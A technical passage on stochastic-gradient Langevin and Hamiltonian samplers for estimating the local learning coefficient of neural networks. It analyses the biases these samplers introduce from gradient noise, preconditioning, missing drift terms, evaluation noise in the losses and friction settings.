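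### Smaller steps, larger batches and lower inverse temperatures

Halving ε or doubling m halves κ. Both require the same number of example gradients, since a chain with half the step size needs twice as many steps to cover the same diffusion time. Smaller steps also reduce discretization bias, while larger batches are easier to process in parallel. For growing datasets, Brosse and colleagues recommend that if ε shrinks as n^(−b) and m grows as n^c, then b + c should equal 2. The total computation is proportional to n, however the user divides the change between ε and m.

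Small steps often keep the effect of gradient noise small in practice. Lau and colleagues used minibatches of 2,048 and a step size of ε = 2 × 10⁻⁷ in experiments on how training settings affect the LLC. Even at nβ = 72,400, those settings would widen the draws by 10% only if the gradient variance in a direction reached about 0.8.

Lowering nβ reduces κ even faster, because κ depends on the square of nβ. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses nβ = 30, ε = 5 × 10⁻⁵, γ = 0.01 and minibatches of 1,024. With these settings, σ² would have to be about 9,000 for gradient noise to have a 10% effect. The chains of 4,000 steps advance the diffusion by a time of only 0.2. By the formula for a quadratic loss, a direction needs a loss curvature of about 0.5 for its variance to come within 5% of its final value in that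 time. Insufficient exploration is therefore a much more likely problem here than gradient noise.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that varying the minibatch size over the range they tried had a negligible effect on the LLC estimates for small transformers trained on linear regression tasks. The formula predicts this when κ is small for every batch size in that range. The test is worth repeating whenever ε or nβ changes.

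Researchers have disagreed about whether minibatches save computation once the steps have to shrink to compensate for minibatch noise. In *On the computational cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Majka, Nagapetyan and colleagues (2026) compared how much computation SGLD and the full-gradient method need to reach a root-mean-square error δ. They corrected an earlier analysis that had found that the computation SGLD needs does not depend on batch size. According to their formulas, full gradients need less computation only when n is below 1/δ and the minibatch is less than a fraction 1 − δn of the data.

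SGLD's advantage in local sampling depends on how small δ must be. In their scaling the posterior has a width of about 1/√n, so measuring a width to within 3% with a million examples requires δ = 0.00003. A million is well above 1/δ, so SGLD needs less computation than full-gradient sampling, but only by a factor of about 30. Comparing only the computation per step would suggest a factor of 2,000 for minibatches of 500. These figures leave out constants, and the theorem assumes that every example's loss is strongly convex. It also covers only quantities that change at a bounded rate as the parameters move. The excess loss grows quadratically near a minimum, and Majka and colleagues warn that the comparison may differ for such quantities.

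### Correcting the injected noise or the gradient

A sampler can inject less noise of its own instead of reducing the gradient noise. Vollmer and colleagues multiply the injected noise by 1 − κ/2, which makes the total variance per step ε(1 + κ²/4). This cuts an excess variance of 2.6% to 0.02%, but it cuts an excess of 160% only to 67%, and above κ = 4 it increases the excess. In their Gaussian example with 1,000 data points, the modified sampler was more accurate than SGLD at every step size tried with minibatches of 200, but less accurate at large step sizes with minibatches of 10. In d dimensions, the method needs the covariance matrix of the gradient noise, which has d² entries and is impractical for a large network unless the sampler keeps only the diagonal. Samplers with momentum can instead offset gradient noise with extra friction.

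Control variates make the gradient estimate itself more accurate. Write ℓ_i for the loss on example i. The sampler computes the full gradient at the checkpoint once, and at each step uses the minibatch only to estimate how the gradient has changed since then:

g = ∇L_n(w*) + (1/m) Σ_i [ ∇ℓ_i(w) − ∇ℓ_i(w*) ]

The sum runs over the minibatch. The estimate is still unbiased, because the subtracted gradients average to ∇L_n(w*), which the first term adds back. The noise is zero at w = w* and small nearby, where the two gradients of each example mostly cancel.

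In the one-direction quadratic case, the only remaining noise comes from variation in curvature between examples. If the examples' curvatures have standard deviation c, the noise variance at displacement u falls from σ² to c²u². With the earlier settings, μ = 10⁻⁴ and c ten times μ, minibatches of 8 would widen the draws by only about 0.2%, compared with 160% for the plain estimate.

Baker, Fearnhead and colleagues (2017), in *Control Variates for Stochastic Gradient MCMC*, bound the noise of this estimator by the squared distance from the centre. For strongly log-concave posteriors, which have a single well-behaved peak, they show that the computation needed to reach a given accuracy after the initial setup does not grow with n, provided the centre lies within a distance of order 1/√n of the posterior mean. In their tests on logistic regression, film-rating prediction and a topic model of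 Wikipedia articles, the advantage over plain SGLD grew with the size of the dataset. Brosse and colleagues found that control variates fixed the failure they had identified, giving draws that approach the posterior at the same rate as full-gradient draws.

Control variates seem ideal for localized sampling because the checkpoint already supplies the centre that other applications have to find by optimization. However, computing ∇L_n(w*) takes a pass over the whole dataset, which can require as much computation as an entire chain. Each step then needs gradients at both w and w*, which doubles the computation per step. The version in *Preferential Subsampling for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2022) avoids the second gradient evaluation by storing every example's gradient at the centre, but for a million examples and 100 million parameters, that would be 10¹⁴ numbers. Without this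 storage, control variates must cut the noise variance by more than half to beat doubling the minibatch.

Control variates may not reduce the gradient noise in a large network. The theory relies on draws staying within about 1/√n of the centre, here the checkpoint w*, but in flat directions only the pull toward the checkpoint, of strength γ, limits them, and the radius it allows doesn't depend on n. With 100 million parameters and γ = 1, the draws could end up 10,000 from the checkpoint. If an example's gradients at w and w* are unrelated by then, their difference has twice the variance of either one. *Stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Nemeth and Fearnhead, 2019) also warns that far from the centre the variance can be substantially larger than with the simple estimator. None of the five samplers in Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark uses control variates, so the benchmark offers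 no evidence on whether they help near a degenerate minimum.

### Noise in the recorded losses

Let s² be the variance of individual examples' losses at a fixed parameter setting. The loss on a minibatch of m examples has an error of variance s²/m. Because each draw uses a fresh minibatch, the mean of these errors over T draws has variance s²/(mT). In Hoogland and colleagues' transformers, whether batch size mattered did not visibly depend on whether the loss was recorded on the minibatch used for the gradient or on a fresh one.

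The remaining random error can be large because the estimator multiplies it by nβ. With s = 1, minibatches of 500, 1,000 recorded draws and nβ = 72,400, evaluation noise alone gives the LLC estimate a standard error of about 100. Reducing that to 10 would take 100 times as many draws.

An error in the baseline loss at w* is worse, because the estimator subtracts the same baseline from every draw in the chain, so further sampling doesn't average the error out. In the example above, computing the baseline on a single minibatch, as in Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark, would give the estimate a standard error of about 3,200, compared with only 1.3 at nβ = 30. The error is as likely to be positive as negative, so it largely cancels in the benchmark's averages over many networks, but it adds to the spread between estimates and could easily obscure a trend across checkpoints. Computing the baseline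 on the full dataset, as Lau and colleagues do, removes this error.

Alternatively, the program can evaluate w* on the same minibatches as the draws and average the differences in loss. An example that is hard for the network at w is usually hard at w* too, so subtracting cancels much of the noise. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.05 per example, the standard error from 1,000 draws falls from about 100 to about 5. This takes one extra forward pass per draw.

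Using the lowest recorded loss as the baseline biases the LLC estimate upward. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, showed this on the one-parameter loss u², whose LLC is ½, at nβ = 10,000. Each recorded loss had an error with standard deviation 0.00025. The lowest of tens of thousands of such losses usually has a large downward error, roughly 0.001 in this case. Multiplying this error by nβ raised the estimate to 11.0. With the true minimum as the baseline and noiseless losses, the estimate was 0.53.

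### Estimating the LLC from a variance

We can also estimate λ without a baseline loss. If the excess loss follows the gamma distribution derived earlier, its variance is λ/(nβ)², so (nβ)² times the variance of the loss estimates λ. The baseline isn't needed because subtracting a constant from every loss doesn't change the variance. Toru Imai proposed this estimator in 2019 and proved that it converges to the learning coefficient under the usual theoretical conditions. It is appealing for checkpoints from the middle of training, where the loss at w* may not be a reliable baseline.

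Evaluation noise biases variance estimates upward. The recorded losses vary both because the parameters move and because the minibatches differ, and the second source adds (nβ)²s²/m to the estimate. With s = 1, m = 500 and nβ = 72,400, that is about ten million. Taking more draws makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias. The covariances used to compute susceptibilities and influence functions are also biased if the program records both quantities on the same minibatch, because their errors are then correlated. Recording them on independent minibatches removes this bias.

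Cai's estimator measures the noise and subtracts it. At each of T retained draws, the program evaluates the loss on k fresh minibatches and stores their mean L̄_t and their sample variance s_t². The estimate is

λ̂ = (nβ)² [ Var(L̄_t) − (1/T) Σ_t s_t²/k ]

where Var is the sample variance across the draws. The proof is short. Averaging k evaluations leaves noise of variance σ_t²/k in L̄_t, so the sample variance of the means is too large, on average, by the mean of σ_t²/k. Each s_t² has expected value σ_t², and the subtraction cancels the excess exactly.

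For any fixed path, repeating only the evaluations would give estimates that average to the true variance of the loss along that path, even if the chain has not mixed or the noise level differs from draw to draw. The evaluation minibatches must be independent of the ones that move the chain, so the losses already computed for the gradients can't be used. Individual estimates can be negative, and replacing those with zero introduces an upward bias.

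The extra evaluations can take a lot of compute. In Cai's neural network experiments, each step used 1,024 examples for the gradient and 32,768 for the loss, in 512 minibatches of 64. The theorem allows minibatches of a single example, so a program that keeps each example's loss could apply the correction to one fresh minibatch of ordinary size, though the result would be noisier.

On the toy loss u², the uncorrected variance gave 6.83 and the corrected one gave 0.58, close to the 0.55 that Cai calculated for that step size. On u²v², the correction reduced the result from 6.68 to 0.43, and the exact continuous-time value is 0.42. These chains used exact gradients, so they tested the correction without minibatch noise.

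Cai then trained five small networks to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and ran five chains at each checkpoint. The averages over the five networks were:

| Epoch | Estimate from mean loss, baseline at w* | Raw variance estimate | Corrected variance estimate | Share of raw estimate removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 3,084 | 1,385 | 55.1% |
| 40 | 253 | 801 | 180 | 77.5% |
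| 100 | 373 | 559 | 228 | 59.2% |

Between epochs 40 and 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the raw estimate fell in all five networks, while the corrected estimate rose in all five. The raw estimate fell because evaluation noise declined by more than the variance of the true loss grew. The noise was substantial even though each recorded loss was averaged over 32,768 examples.

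The 77.5% figure is specific to this set-up. The share at epoch 40 was 88.2% with half the tether radius and 62.5% with four times the radius. Between those two radii, the corrected estimate went from 65 to 840. The late rise was more robust, appearing in 19 of 20 combinations of network and radius.

Cai's correction doesn't change the draws, so it doesn't correct for gradient noise, discretization bias or a chain that is too short. Gradient noise and discretization bias are more serious for this estimator because a stiff direction's contribution is proportional to the square of the variance of the draws. In the earlier example, minibatches of 8 would multiply that contribution by about 7 instead of 2.6.

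Using a variance also doesn't remove the effect of a slope at the checkpoint. A loss that is exactly linear with gradient g has no curvature, yet the corrected estimate is (nβ)²‖g‖²/γ and the estimate from the mean loss is −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ. This may explain why the two estimates had opposite signs at epoch 1. When Cai also subtracted the linear part of the loss along each path, the late rise remained in only two of the five networks at the main radius. Removing the evaluation noise revealed a real change in how the loss varies around these checkpoints, but the experiment doesn't establish that the LLC rose.

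## Preconditioned and adaptive samplers

SGLD uses one step size for every parameter, so the stiffest direction slows down all the others. For a quadratic loss with total curvatures a = 100 and a = 1 in two directions, keeping the variance in the stiff direction within 3% of its correct value requires a step size ε of about 0.001. The sampler then spreads out along the stiff direction in about 30 steps but needs about 3,000 along the soft one.

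With step sizes of 0.001 for the stiff direction and 0.1 for the soft one, the sampler would spread out along both in 30 steps, with the same small bias. Preconditioned samplers aim for this by multiplying the step size ε by a separate factor G_i for each parameter.

### The condition on drift and noise

The sampler multiplies both the drift of parameter i and the variance of its injected noise by G_i. If the factors G_i never change, this is ordinary SGLD in the rescaled coordinates w_i/√G_i, so it samples the same localized posterior, including the tether.

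A factor that varies with position needs an extra term. Ma, Chen and Fox (2015), in *A Complete Recipe for Stochastic Gradient MCMC*, give the general condition. To sample a density proportional to exp(−H(z)), a continuous random process can take the form

dz = [ −(D + Q) ∇H + Γ ] dt + √(2D) dB,  with Γ_i = Σ_j ∂(D_ij + Q_ij)/∂z_j

Here D is a positive semidefinite matrix that sets the noise, and Q is a skew-symmetric matrix that makes the process circulate without adding noise. Both may depend on z. Ma and colleagues also prove the converse: under a mild integrability condition, every continuous Markov process with this density as its unique stationary distribution has this form. (Their printed discrete update subtracts Γ instead of adding it, so an implementer should take the sign from the formula above.)

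Preconditioned Langevin samplers use Q = 0. Setting D = G/2 and H = −log p gives

dW = ½ [ G ∇log p + Γ ] dt + √G dB,  with Γ_i = Σ_j ∂G_ij/∂w_j

The flow argument used earlier for the Langevin diffusion explains the extra term. In one dimension, the rescaled drift carries particles past a point at a rate of ½Gp′, and the random motion produces a flow of −½(Gp)′ = −½Gp′ − ½G′p. The first part cancels the flow from the rescaled drift, which leaves a flow of −½G′p towards places where G is small. The extra drift ½G′ cancels this remaining flow. Without the extra drift, the particles settle into a density proportional to p/G, because they leave regions with large steps sooner than regions with small ones.

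### RMSProp-SGLD

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics for Deep Neural Networks*, took their factors from RMSProp, a training method that divides each parameter's gradient by a running root mean square of its recent values. The core of the version that Hitchcock and Hoogland benchmarked is as follows, with every operation applied to each parameter separately:

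```
inputs: as for SGLD, plus decay rate b and stability constant δ

v ← vector of d ones
at each step:
    g ← gradient of the minibatch's average loss at w
    v ← b·v + (1 − b)·g²
    G ← 1/(δ + √v)
    η ← d independent standard normal numbers
    w ← w − (ε·G/2)·[nβ·g + γ·(w − w*)] + √(ε·G)·η
```

The second line of the loop updates the running average of squared gradients, which covers roughly the last 1/(1 − b) steps. The third line turns this average into a factor G that is large for parameters with small gradients, and the stability constant δ prevents division by zero. The last line is the SGLD update with ε replaced by εG in both the drift and the noise. It omits the Γ term, which Li and colleagues include in their algorithm but recommend dropping to save computation.

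Li and colleagues use b = 0.99 and δ = 10⁻⁵ by default, while the TensorFlow version uses 0.95 and 10⁻⁸. Hitchcock and Hoogland give no values. The differences matter, as does the starting value of v. Li and colleagues start v at zero, so at b = 0.99 each parameter's first step size is about ten times its usual value. If a parameter's first gradient is zero, its first step size is ε/δ.

Starting at one avoids this but makes the early steps very small. If a typical minibatch gradient is 0.0045, the initial value takes about 1,100 steps to fade to the level of the squared gradients. In a chain of only 200 steps, the factors would stay nearly equal throughout, so the sampler would in effect be plain SGLD. Hitchcock and Hoogland avoid the problem in their benchmark by discarding the first 45,000 of 50,000 steps.

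The rescaling also limits how far a steep loss can move a parameter, although the algorithm has no explicit limit on the drift. Since v is always at least (1 − b)g², the ratio of g to √v can never exceed 1/√(1 − b), which is 10 at b = 0.99. The loss gradient can therefore move a parameter by at most 5εnβ in one step, though the pull of the tether has no such limit. The limit on the gradient's effect helps to explain why Hitchcock and Hoogland saw fewer spikes in the loss traces of an attention head with RMSProp-SGLD than with SGLD.

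### What the running average measures

Near a minimum, the squared gradient of a parameter has two sources. If the loss has curvature μ along that parameter and the gradients of individual examples have variance σ², the average settles at about

v ≈ σ²/m + μ² E[u²]

where u is the displacement from the minimum. The first term is gradient noise and the second comes from the slope of the loss. Suppose, as in the well-specified case considered earlier, that σ² = μ. With a weak tether, E[u²] is about 1/(nβμ), and the formula becomes

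v ≈ μ (1/m + 1/(nβ))

Either way, √v is proportional to √μ. εGa now controls both the bias and the speed of a direction, and it is proportional to μ/√μ = √μ, so a curvature ratio of 100 shrinks to 10. If the stiff direction in the opening example again took 30 steps, the soft one would need about 300 instead of 3,000. The effect of gradient noise on the draws also becomes more even across directions by the same amount. Making all directions equally fast would require dividing by v instead of √v.

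The improvement depends on gradient noise being larger in stiffer directions. If noise dominates and has the same variance for every parameter, the factors are all equal and the ratio remains 100. Kim, Song and Liang (2020), in *Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics Algorithms with Adaptive Drifts*, cite Staib and colleagues (2019), who showed that this kind of rescaling makes gradient noise equal in all directions near a stationary point, though that does not necessarily make the curvature equal.

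A separate factor for each parameter also can't help when the stiff and soft directions are mixtures of parameters. If the loss is steep along u + v and shallow along u − v, then u and v have gradients of the same typical size and get the same factor. Li and colleagues tested their sampler on a more favourable case, a two-parameter Gaussian with variances 0.16 and 1 along the parameter axes. The sampler estimated the covariance more accurately than SGLD and produced less correlated draws, particularly at large step sizes.

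The values of ε for the two samplers are not comparable, because RMSProp-SGLD multiplies ε by about 220 when a typical minibatch gradient is 0.0045. When gradient noise dominates, this factor also grows with the square root of the batch size m, so quadrupling m doubles the actual step size. A test of this sampler's sensitivity to batch size therefore has to change ε as well, or it will mix the effects of batch size and step size.

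### The missing drift term

Li and colleagues argue that leaving out Γ adds a term of order (1 − b)²/b³ to the mean squared error, or about 0.0001 at b = 0.99. They reason that Γ is very small because it comes from differentiating G with respect to the current parameters, and only the newest gradient in the running average, with weight 1 − b, depends on them.

*On the Convergence of Locally Adaptive and Scalable Diffusion-Based Sampling Methods* (Rensmeyer and Niggemann, 2024) shows that the Γ Li and colleagues compute is too small. As ε shrinks, the chain hardly moves within the averaging window, so even the older gradients in the average were computed near the current position, and G becomes a function of that position. The correct Γ is then larger than theirs by a factor of 1/(1 − b). In one dimension, a sampler with their Γ has a stationary density proportional to p/G^b, and one that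 omits Γ has a density proportional to p/G. The original proof assumed that the stationary distribution was the posterior. It also requires v to stay away from zero, which bounded gradients do not ensure.

For a quadratic loss with exact gradients, G is roughly proportional to 1/|u|, so the sampled density is proportional to |u| exp(−au²/2). This density is almost zero at the minimum, where the correct density is highest. Its variance is 2/a instead of 1/a, so a stiff direction contributes 1 to the LLC estimate instead of ½. Rensmeyer and Niggemann confirmed the predicted shapes by running several samplers of this type on a standard normal distribution for ten million steps each, with full gradients, ε = 10⁻⁴ and b = 0.9.

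Li and colleagues' accurate results on their Gaussian are consistent with this because the two tests used very different time scales. At ε = 0.3, one of the step sizes Li and colleagues plotted, the chain's position decorrelates within about ten steps, while an average with b = 0.99 covers about a hundred. The average is then nearly constant, and a constant factor causes no bias. In Rensmeyer and Niggemann's test, the position took about 20,000 steps to decorrelate, and the average covered ten.

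The bias is therefore large only if the chain moves slowly compared with the averaging window and the slope of the loss contributes noticeably to v. In the well-specified case, the slope's contribution is m/(nβ) times that of the noise. With minibatches of 500 and nβ = 72,400, that ratio is 0.007, and the variance of the draws is at most about 0.7% too large. With minibatches of 1,024 and nβ = 30, the ratio is 34, and the variance in slow directions can be over 90% too large.

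Halving ε, the check suggested earlier for plain SGLD, can make this error worse because the running average then follows the chain more closely. If the estimate rises as ε falls, the missing term is a plausible cause. Shrinking 1 − b in proportion to ε keeps the averaging window fixed in diffusion time.

Li and colleagues' other experiments are unlikely to reveal this kind of bias. On handwritten digits, their largest fully connected network had a test error of 1.24% with the preconditioned sampler and 1.40% with SGLD, but better predictions don't show that the draws have the right spread. In a logistic regression, they compared estimated weights with those from a long run of an exact sampler, but averages of weights can be correct even when the draws spread too widely on both sides.

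A second, smaller error arises because the sampler uses each gradient both to update v and to take the step, so an unusually large minibatch gradient shrinks its own step. If the noise is normally distributed and dominates v, this multiplies the average pull of the loss by about b. The variance in stiff directions is then about 1% too large at b = 0.99 and 5% at b = 0.95.

Restoring the full Γ requires second derivatives of the loss, which Rensmeyer and Niggemann estimate would roughly double the time and memory per step. Freezing the factors takes much less of both. *High Accuracy Uncertainty-Aware Interatomic Force Modeling with Equivariant Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) uses a sampler with momentum that adapts the factors during an initial phase, when exact convergence cannot be expected, and then holds them constant. From then on, the standard convergence results for small steps apply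 again. For a chain around a checkpoint, one could adapt v during burn-in and freeze it before recording any losses, which would remove both errors described here. However, frozen factors can't adjust if the chain later enters a region with much higher curvature, such as the arms of u²v².

### Flat directions and the tether

Hitchcock and Hoogland list several ways a network can have exactly flat directions. One is a dead ReLU, a unit whose output is zero for every training example. Its outgoing weights are always multiplied by zero, so their loss gradients are zero on every minibatch. In RMSProp-SGLD, v then decays to zero for these weights and their step size becomes ε/δ, so the stability constant δ, which most users treat as a numerical detail, affects how fast they move.

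Only the tether acts on such a parameter, so its total curvature is γ and the chain is stable only if εγ/δ is below 4. With γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, Li and colleagues' δ of 10⁻⁵ gives a ratio of 0.1 and a variance 2.6% too large. TensorFlow's default of 10⁻⁸ would give a ratio of 100 in the same algorithm, and each step would multiply the displacement from the checkpoint by about −49. If δ is far above every √v, all the preconditioning factors are about 1/δ and the sampler is effectively SGLD with step size ε/δ.

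The sampler's behavior in flat directions also depends on how the program treats the tether. In both Li and colleagues' algorithm and Hitchcock and Hoogland's pseudocode, the running average covers only the loss gradient, but G rescales everything, including the tether's pull. If the scaling factors in G are held fixed, this samples the intended distribution.

A program could instead rescale the loss gradient and the noise but not the pull toward the checkpoint. The drift would then be the same as if the pull were also rescaled but had strength γ/G_i, so the chain would sample a posterior with a different tether strength for each parameter. In a flat direction with δ = 10⁻⁵, the tether radius would be about 316 times too large.

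Rensmeyer and Niggemann point out a third variant, in the official TensorFlow code for Li and colleagues' sampler. Unlike the paper's version, the code includes the gradient of the log prior in the running average. For a localized posterior, this gradient is the pull of the tether. If that pull enters at full scale, v in a flat direction is about γ, and the factor is about 1/√γ no matter how small δ is. This makes a δ of 10⁻⁸ much safer. But the pull contains no minibatch noise, so the average follows the parameter's position and the bias from the missing drift term returns.

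| Treatment of the tether | Step size in a flat direction | Variance in a flat direction |
|---|---|---|
| Pull rescaled, not in the average | ε/δ | 1/γ (correct) |
| Pull not rescaled, not in the average | ε/δ for the noise, ε for the pull | 1/(γδ) |
| Pull rescaled and in the average | about ε/√γ | between 1/γ and about 2/γ |

The table assumes small steps. Running a library's sampler on a constant loss, where the correct variance is exactly 1/γ, shows which of the three it uses and whether ε and δ are compatible.

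### Adding an Adam term to the drift

Kim and colleagues adapt only the drift. Their sampler borrows from Adam, a training method that keeps running averages of both the gradient and its square. Let U be the negative logarithm of the localized posterior. With m̄ the running average of its minibatch gradient, V the running average of the squared gradient and A a constant called the bias factor, the update is

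Δw = −(ε/2) [ ∇U + A m̄/√(V + δ) ] + √ε η

The gradient ∇U is a minibatch estimate. The injected noise has the same variance for every parameter, as in SGLD. Kim and colleagues intend the added term to help the chain escape saddle points and cross narrow valleys. They state that the chain's averages converge to posterior averages if the step size is small enough, and they place no restriction on A. Rensmeyer and Niggemann object that for large A and small ε the algorithm is just Adam, which descends to a minimum instead of sampling around it.

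For small steps and exact gradients, m̄ approaches the gradient and √V approaches its absolute value, so the added term becomes a pull of constant strength towards the minimum. In one dimension, the sampled density near a quadratic minimum is then proportional to exp(−au²/2 − A|u|). The draws are therefore too narrow, whereas those of RMSProp-SGLD are too wide. With A = 1, the variance is 92% of the correct value when a = 100, 47% when a = 1 and 2% when a = 0.01. The error is largest in soft directions, which adaptive methods are meant to help.

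Large gradient noise reduces this bias, because √V is then roughly the standard deviation s of the minibatch gradient of U, and the added term multiplies the drift by 1 + A/s. With nβ = 72,400, minibatches of 500 and a per-example gradient variance of 10⁻⁴, s is about 32, so the sampler's variance is only about 3% too small. The term therefore also has little effect on speed under these conditions.

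Kim and colleagues report that their sampler estimates the covariance of a strongly correlated two-parameter Gaussian as accurately as SGLD does. They used A = 0.1, which makes the bias small, and a step size at which SGLD is inaccurate. The constant-step formula, including the gradient noise they added, gives SGLD a variance of 0.21 in the narrow direction, where the correct value is 0.1. Equal accuracy in this test is therefore weak evidence that the added term is harmless.

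Hitchcock and Hoogland use the name AdamSGLD for a different algorithm. It rescales the noise as well as the drift, so it is RMSProp-SGLD with the current loss gradient replaced by a running average. It doesn't have the constant inward pull of the original, but it also omits the Γ term. It adds a delay too, because the averaged gradient partly reflects where the chain was several steps ago.

For fixed factors and a quadratic loss, the delay increases the variance of the draws by about 2b₁/(1 − b₁) times as much as ordinary discretization does, where b₁ is the decay rate of the gradient average. At b₁ = 0.9, the value Kim and colleagues use, this factor is 18. A direction with εGa = 0.1 has a variance 48% too large, compared with 2.6% for RMSProp-SGLD. The averaging doesn't remove gradient noise in exchange, because each minibatch's error still enters in full, spread over more steps. The printed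 pseudocode also divides the averages by 1 − b^t starting from t = 0, which divides by zero, so the counter should start at 1.

### One adaptive step size for all parameters

A sampler can avoid the Γ term by using one step size that changes during sampling and is shared by all parameters. Without Γ, the sampler spends too little time where its steps are long, but this error is a known factor at each draw, so weighting each draw by its step size corrects it. RMSProp-SGLD cannot use this correction because it gives each parameter its own step size, so no single weight is correct for a whole draw.

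*Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang, 2025) uses this approach in a sampler called SA-SGLD. The sampler keeps a running average of the squared norm of the whole gradient and shortens the step when that average rises, within fixed upper and lower limits. The paper proves that the long-run error of the weighted averages is proportional to the base step size. The proof assumes a limit on how fast the gradient can grow, as do the guarantees for SGLD discussed earlier.

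On a small network trained to recognize handwritten digits, with a Gaussian prior, SA-SGLD reached 95.25% accuracy and SGLD reached 95.23%, and the other measures were also nearly the same. With a horseshoe prior, which favours parameters near zero and creates sharp funnels in the posterior, SA-SGLD reached 98.12% and SGLD reached 98.03%, and SA-SGLD remained stable at step sizes where SGLD diverged. The Gaussian result is probably more relevant to the localized posterior, which has a Gaussian tether, though a degenerate loss can also create sharp regions.

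Adapting over time is also less useful when the chain starts at a minimum. Leimkuhler, Lohmann and Whalley (2025), in *A Langevin sampling algorithm inspired by the Adam optimizer*, introduced the underlying method and found that most of its benefit for an image classifier came while the chain was moving from random parameters to low loss. They found much less need for adaptive steps near a minimum, but expect that larger models could behave differently.

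A shared step size does not fix the original problem of unequal curvatures, since the ratio between the two directions stays at 100. It is also a weak safeguard in a large network. If a million parameters have equally noisy gradients, the gradient of one parameter must grow to about a thousand times the typical size to double the squared norm. By the time the sampler shortens its steps, that parameter could already be far from the minimum.

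## Samplers with momentum

Preconditioned samplers speed up a chain by giving each parameter its own step size. Samplers with momentum let the chain continue in its current direction, so it travels steadily along a soft direction instead of wandering back and forth.

Samplers with momentum come from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). Let U(w) = nβL_n(w) + (γ/2)‖w − w*‖², the negative logarithm of the localized posterior up to a constant. HMC treats w as the position of a puck sliding without friction on a surface of height U(w). It gives the puck a random momentum, follows its motion for many small steps, accepts or rejects the end point with a Metropolis test, and then repeats with a new momentum. The motion conserves the sum of the potential energy U and the kinetic energy, so the puck can travel far and still reach a point that the test will probably accept. Every small step needs the gradient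 over the full dataset.

### Why minibatches heat the system

*Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Chen, Fox and Guestrin, 2014) examined what happens when a minibatch estimate replaces the full-data gradient. Errors in the estimate randomly perturb the momentum, which adds energy on average.

In one direction of a quadratic loss, the average energy should be 1, half kinetic and half potential. Each step adds κ, the ratio of gradient noise to injected noise that SGLD would have at the same step size, and without friction nothing removes this added energy. Chen and colleagues simulated U = u²/2 with settings that make κ equal to 0.02, so their 15,000 steps would add about 300 units of energy. The simulated path moved far outside the correct region. They also proved that the noise steadily increases the entropy of the distribution, which pushes it towards a uniform one.

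Drawing a new momentum periodically limits the heating but doesn't eliminate it. A second simulation, with two separate minima, drew a new momentum every 50 steps. The system gained 0.02 units of energy per step, so it still gained a full unit between draws, and the sampled density was clearly wrong unless the Metropolis test was restored.

### Friction as a noise correction

Chen and colleagues' remedy, stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC), adds friction that drains energy as fast as the noise supplies it. With the tether, the sampler is:

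```
inputs: as for SGLD, plus friction α and
        noise estimate κ̂ (between 0 and α)

r ← √(ε/2) · (d independent standard normal numbers)
at each step:
    g ← gradient of the minibatch's average loss at w
    η ← d independent standard normal numbers
    r ← (1 − α)·r                              (friction)
    r ← r − (ε/2)·[nβ·g + γ·(w − w*)]          (loss and tether)
    r ← r + √(ε·(α − κ̂))·η                     (injected noise)
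    w ← w + r
```

The vector r is the momentum, scaled to equal the distance the parameters move in one step. Friction shrinks it by a fraction α, the gradient and the tether then change it, and the last two lines add noise and move the parameters. When α = 1, the sampler discards its momentum at every step, and if κ̂ = 0 as well, it is exactly SGLD with step size ε.

The energy balance shows why this works. For small α, friction removes about α times the total energy at each step, while gradient noise adds κ and the injected noise adds α − κ̂. If κ̂ = κ, the additions sum to α, and the energy settles at its correct value of 1. Chen and colleagues proved that in continuous time the target is then the unique stationary distribution. Ma and colleagues derive the same correction from their general condition that noise in the momentum must have a matching friction term.

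For a direction with total curvature a, solving for the stationary variance as before gives

v = [1 + (κ − κ̂)/α] / [ a (1 − εa/(8 − 4α)) ]

When friction is low, the discretization bias is about half that of SGLD at the same ε, and the chain is stable for εa up to nearly 8, compared with 4 for SGLD.

Hitchcock and Hoogland print a version of SGHMC that needs two changes. It injects noise of variance 2αε, twice what a drift of ε/2 requires, which would double the variance of the draws and therefore the LLC estimate. It also updates the parameters with the old momentum instead of the new one, which lowers the stability limit to εa = 2α. They report accurate SGHMC estimates at some step sizes, so either their code differs from the printed version or another error, such as too short a chain, offsets the doubling.

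### Setting the noise estimate to zero

As with the corrected form of SGLD, a full noise estimate is impractical for a large network. Chen and colleagues keep only its diagonal for large models, and mention setting the estimate to zero as the simplest choice. They set it to zero in their neural network experiments, relying on small steps to keep κ small. Setting the estimate to zero has become the usual practice. The *SGMCMC samplers* page in SGMCMCJax's documentation repeats the recommendation to use zero with a friction of 0.01, and Normal Computing's *posteriors* library uses the same two values as defaults. Hitchcock and Hoogland's version has no noise estimate.

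With κ̂ = 0, the variance is too large by a factor of 1 + κ/α, so low friction magnifies the effect of gradient noise. Take the earlier example with a million examples, minibatches of 500, ε = 10⁻⁴ and a gradient variance of 10⁻⁴. Leaving out discretization bias, a stiff direction that should contribute ½ to the LLC estimate gives:

| Friction α | Excess variance | Contribution to the LLC |
|---|---|---|
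| 1 (SGLD) | 3% | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 26% | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 262% | 1.81 |

A step size that is safe for SGLD can therefore be far too large for SGHMC with default friction.

### How much faster momentum makes the chain

With exact gradients, momentum greatly reduces the number of steps needed. The example is again a quadratic loss whose stiffest direction limits the step size. The table gives the number of steps the softest direction needs to come within 5% of its final variance, with the discretization bias in the stiffest direction held at 2.6% for both samplers.

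| Ratio of total curvatures | SGLD | SGHMC | Best friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,000 | 90 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 300,000 | 900 | 0.006 |

The number of steps needed grows in proportion to the curvature ratio for SGLD, and to its square root for SGHMC. The best friction for SGHMC is about √(2εa), where a is the total curvature of the softest direction. This friction is just enough to stop the chain from oscillating there. In a localized posterior, the softest directions are the flat ones, where a equals γ, so the best friction is about √(2εγ).

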